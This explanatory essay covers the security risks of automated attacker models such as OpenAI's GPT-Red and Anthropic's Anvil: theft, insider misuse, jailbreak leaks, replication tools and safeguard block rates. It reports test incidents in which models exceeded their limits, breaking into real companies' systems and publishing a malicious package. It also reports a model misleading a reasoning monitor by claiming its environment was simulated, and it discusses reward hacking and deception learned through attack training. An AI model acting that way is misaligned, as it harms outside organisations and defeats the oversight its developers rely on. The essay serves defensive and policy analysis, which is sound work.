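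To steal Anvil, a thief would need the software and instructions that direct the attack, as well as a Claude model without its safeguards. The software is probably much smaller than the model and easier to steal. A thief who got only the software could connect it to another model, but Anvil's success depends heavily on the strength of the model that runs it.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how it protects GPT-Red. It hasn't said where it keeps the weights, how it controls access to them or whether it guards them more closely than an ordinary model's. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description would help a thief. But OpenAI could say whether an independent security team has tested the protection, because that wouldn't reveal how it works.

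### Misuse by insiders

An employee could misuse GPT-Red without stealing it, by giving it an unauthorized target and keeping the attacks it found. This would take little skill, because GPT-Red responds well to general advice about strategy. Wallace and colleagues also wanted an attacker that OpenAI's staff could use in many settings, which probably means that more people can run it. The paper has 18 authors, and OpenAI doesn't say how many other employees have access, whether it records their requests or whether anyone must approve a new target.

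The best-documented failure of such controls happened at Anthropic and involved Claude models with their biological weapons filters off, rather than a purpose-built attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors had access to these models and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the filters would have flagged.

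Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors' checks would not have stopped even the least capable group of would-be chemical or biological attackers that it plans for. It acknowledged that, before April 2026, one of these vendors could probably have hired such a person, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the contractors' messages, but by then the contractors would already have received any dangerous answers.

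Staff could misuse an internal attacker without being noticed, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. A colleague who sees a strange request may assume it is part of the job. A log that users can't switch off would help, especially if someone compared each target it recorded with the work the user had been assigned.

Outside testing gives more people unusual access. For tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI did special work to secure this arrangement. The access made the tests more thorough, but it also made the models' safety depend partly on another organization's staff and security.

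### Leaks of the attacks

A leaked attack would usually do less lasting harm than a stolen attacker, because the developer can fix the weakness it exploits. But attacks are easier to leak. A jailbreak may be only a page of text, which someone could photograph or paste into a private message.

When Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts on testing its models, it wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests. It warned that the information would probably be sensitive, so the work needed trusted partners and strong information security. Developers also have to protect material like Anvil's library of past sessions, because a thief wouldn't have to sort the useful attacks from the failures.

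The harm from a leak depends on what leaks and how quickly the targets change. A universal jailbreak would be worse than most leaks. Anthropic's newer classifiers for hidden reasoning stop nearly all replayed attacks, so an old collection of attacks would be of little use against them. The same attacks might work for much longer against a product that still runs on an older model.

Developers can reduce the risk by fixing a flaw before telling many people about it, and by leaving working attacks out of reports where the success rate is enough. They can't remove the risk entirely, because the engineers who repair a filter usually need to see the attacks that got through.

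### Building a copy

Christopher Choquette-Choo of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that training an attacker like GPT-Red was "not a trivial thing". Given the size of the training run, he is probably right that few groups could repeat it.

Published research shows that people can build useful attackers with much less:

- **RL-Hammer**, whose code is public, succeeded in 72% of its test cases against GPT-5.
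- **PISmith**, by Yin and colleagues (2026), is an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to test defences against prompt injection.
- **Claudini** showed that a general coding agent running on Claude could develop new attack algorithms from existing ones.

RL-Hammer, PISmith and Claudini are all narrower than GPT-Red. RL-Hammer's attacks often failed against models it had not trained on. Wallace and colleagues group PISmith with earlier work that used narrow goals and few kinds of scenario. Claudini worked on one well-studied kind of attack and needed access to the target model's internals, according to Intelligibberish's *An AI Agent Just Taught Itself to Jailbreak Every Safety Model* (2026). Outsiders have that access to open-weight models but not to Claude or GPT-5.6.

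Intelligibberish argues that Claudini's results would be worse for defenders without its limits, which included a fixed computing budget and the need for access to the model's internals. This is plausible for the budget, since anyone with enough money can buy more computing power, but the need for access is much harder to get around.

People who don't want to build their own attacker can use ready-made software. The attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* came from HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that runs an attacking model against a target and scores the replies. The study's best method succeeded far less often than Anvil did in its hacking tests, though the two sets of tasks are very different.

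Governments have built automated attackers too. Anthropic reports that the American and British testing institutes made a system that improves an attack step by step. It turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. The institutes had more access than a criminal would, but they showed that a skilled group outside the largest AI companies can automate the search for better attacks.

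Choquette-Choo's claim is therefore convincing about GPT-Red but less reassuring about attackers in general. A criminal who wants to rob the users of one shopping agent needs only one attack that works on that agent, and doesn't need the world's best attacker to find it.

### Using a public model as the attacker

Someone who can't train an attacker might try to build their own version of Anvil with an ordinary Claude account. Anthropic's tests suggest this would be difficult. According to 智东西, when Anthropic turned on safeguards for Anvil's own attacking model, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, and 85% of the blocked sessions ended at the first request.

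Three unblocked sessions in 100 could still be enough to find something. Anvil used 649 sessions in its tests on hidden reasoning, and 3% of that is about 19. But the customer would also have had about 630 sessions blocked, which should make the account easy to spot.

Anthropic also looks for misuse after Claude has replied. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system, in use since June, in which Claude assesses a conversation and flags it for investigation if it may be harmful. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It doesn't block anything, and Anthropic says it may miss people who try to get around the safeguards.

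The 97% figure may also overstate how well the safeguards on the attacking model would work against determined criminals. Anthropic built Anvil to get past the defender's safeguards, and its sessions may have included no attempt to hide their purpose from those on the attacking model, so someone who disguised the work might get further.

Safeguards are easier to avoid with open-weight models. A person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the safety classifier and remove much of the model's safety training. No company sees their requests, so nobody can close their account for planning an attack, although the target's developer may still notice the attack when it arrives.

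People already combine models in this way, as the outside experts did with their helper models in Anthropic's hacking test. An open-weight attacker would probably be weaker than Anvil as long as the best open-weight models trail Claude. The filters on Claude therefore give defenders some extra time, but how much depends on what other developers release.

### Whether GPT-Red's lead will last

Each new general model could narrow the lead that attack training gave GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 already performed about as well as GPT-Red on OpenAI's easier data-theft scenarios, and a stronger general model might solve some of the harder ones too. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the comparison OpenAI published doesn't include any general model newer than GPT-5.5.

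Outsiders could also build attackers from models that anyone can download. Once an open-weight model matches GPT-5.5, they will have roughly the same starting point that OpenAI had for GPT-Red. They will still need scenarios, defenders to practise on and a great deal of computing power, but they may be able to produce a dangerous attacker without matching OpenAI's training run.

Outsiders may still not catch up with OpenAI's best attacker, because OpenAI can train a new one from each new model. Defenders will probably improve too, so an outsider who matches GPT-Red in two years may face models that have trained against several of its successors. The danger would be greatest for products that still run on today's models.

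### Harm done during tests

GPT-Red has attacked at least one system in real use, a vending machine, where the potential for harm was limited. The more serious accidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 happened during tests of general models' hacking ability. Anthropic found three such incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. Anthropic found a fourth while preparing records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

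| Developer and model | How the model reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | Exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test environment | Accessed Hugging Face's production systems |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | Attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and took data and login details |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The same mistake | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems |
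| Anthropic, internal research model | The same mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | The same mistake | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

None of these models was built to attack other AI models, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often GPT-Red or Anvil would do something similar. But internal attackers need some of the same precautions. GPT-Red can write and run programs in a terminal. In Anvil's hacking tests, the defender carries out working attacks on practice software, and an open internet connection could let those attacks reach real computers.

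Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents. Those safeguards would be less dependable in an Anvil test, because Anvil is meant to get past them, so isolating the test environment would be much more important.

In Anthropic's incidents, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but nobody had verified this. Anthropic now says that carefully checking every possible connection could have helped, as could instructions naming the systems the model was allowed to attack. Such checks may not be enough on their own, because in the OpenAI incident the models found a way out that the company didn't know about.

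Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took several unauthorized actions. The security company Sophos concludes that permission to attack one target doesn't limit where an agent will go. It advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown it can't.

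Anthropic could have caught its incidents much earlier with better monitoring. It started reading its records on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two affected organizations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. The first search left out some records and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as those four.

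Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

That failure is especially relevant to GPT-Red, which learned to write text that misleads other models, including text that imitates their reasoning. The same techniques might mislead an AI monitor that reads GPT-Red's work. A fixed rule that blocks all connections to outside computers is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on what GPT-Red writes.

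Instructions to stay within the test may not be enough either. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

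### Whether attack training makes a model worse

A model rewarded for deceiving other models might also become less honest with its developer, ignore instructions more often, or look for ways around its limits. This would make an internal attacker harder to control and its reports harder to trust.

A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In August 2026, Anthropic discussed a model trained to exploit flawed rewards and warned that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. This case applies only partly to attackers, because OpenAI wants GPT-Red to find flaws in defenders, whereas no developer wants a model to cheat its scoring. But OpenAI's attackers sometimes cheated the scoring too, by exploiting ambiguous rules to win.

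OpenAI didn't reward attacks that broke a scenario's rules, which should have encouraged GPT-Red to stay within set limits. It also mixed in ordinary training in honesty and following instructions, which may have helped and shows that OpenAI took the risk seriously. But outsiders can't tell how well this mixture worked, because Wallace and colleagues don't report how GPT-Red would have behaved without it or how its honesty compares with GPT-5.5's.

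Anthropic has some evidence that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning can help. When it did this, its models became less likely to twist evidence in favour of carrying on with a task, which was one of the main faults it had found in the Mythos 5 incident. It could not find a single cause of the fault, which did not become more common during the training runs it examined. These were general models, so an attacker rewarded thousands of times for deception might respond differently.

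An agent attacker such as Anvil avoids this risk because Anthropic doesn't train it to attack. It can still inherit any faults in its underlying Claude model, and it runs without the usual safeguards.

### What developers should publish

Publishing research on attackers helps other developers defend their models, because they can copy a training method, test their own products and avoid defences that have already failed. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes, as others who also discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks did with OpenAI's paper.

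Some developers have shared attacks as well as methods. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says that the company gave away expensive red-teaming material to help others build safer models, and that people downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. The number of downloads suggests there was demand for the dataset, but it doesn't show how many of those people used it for defence.

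Human attackers can learn from the same publications. A description of GPT-Red's training is of limited use to a criminal who can't afford the training run. Public code is more useful, and a working attack is even more useful because anyone can copy it without training a model.

OpenAI published some working attacks. Its paper prints eight randomly chosen examples of GPT-Red's prompt injections, with goals such as stealing passwords or company data. Older models, including GPT-5.5 in some cases, followed the injected instructions, while GPT-5.6 resisted them. The examples let readers judge the attacks, but the paper came out within weeks of GPT-5.6's release, so some customers may still have been using the older models. OpenAI was more careful with a jailbreak about a chemical weapon, printing the attack but hiding the defender's answer.

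Anthropic faced a similar choice about its hacking incidents. It published a record of the Mythos 5 attack so that other researchers could study it, and withheld the other records to protect the organizations involved. Criminals probably learned little from the published record, because the models had mostly used basic techniques.

The case for publishing general methods and test results is fairly strong, because several companies had developed similar methods by 2026 and the groups best able to repeat a very large training run are other major developers. Publishing working attacks on current models is harder to justify, since the developers who need to fix the flaw can receive them privately. Private warnings do less for open-weight models, because people may keep using copies they have already downloaded.
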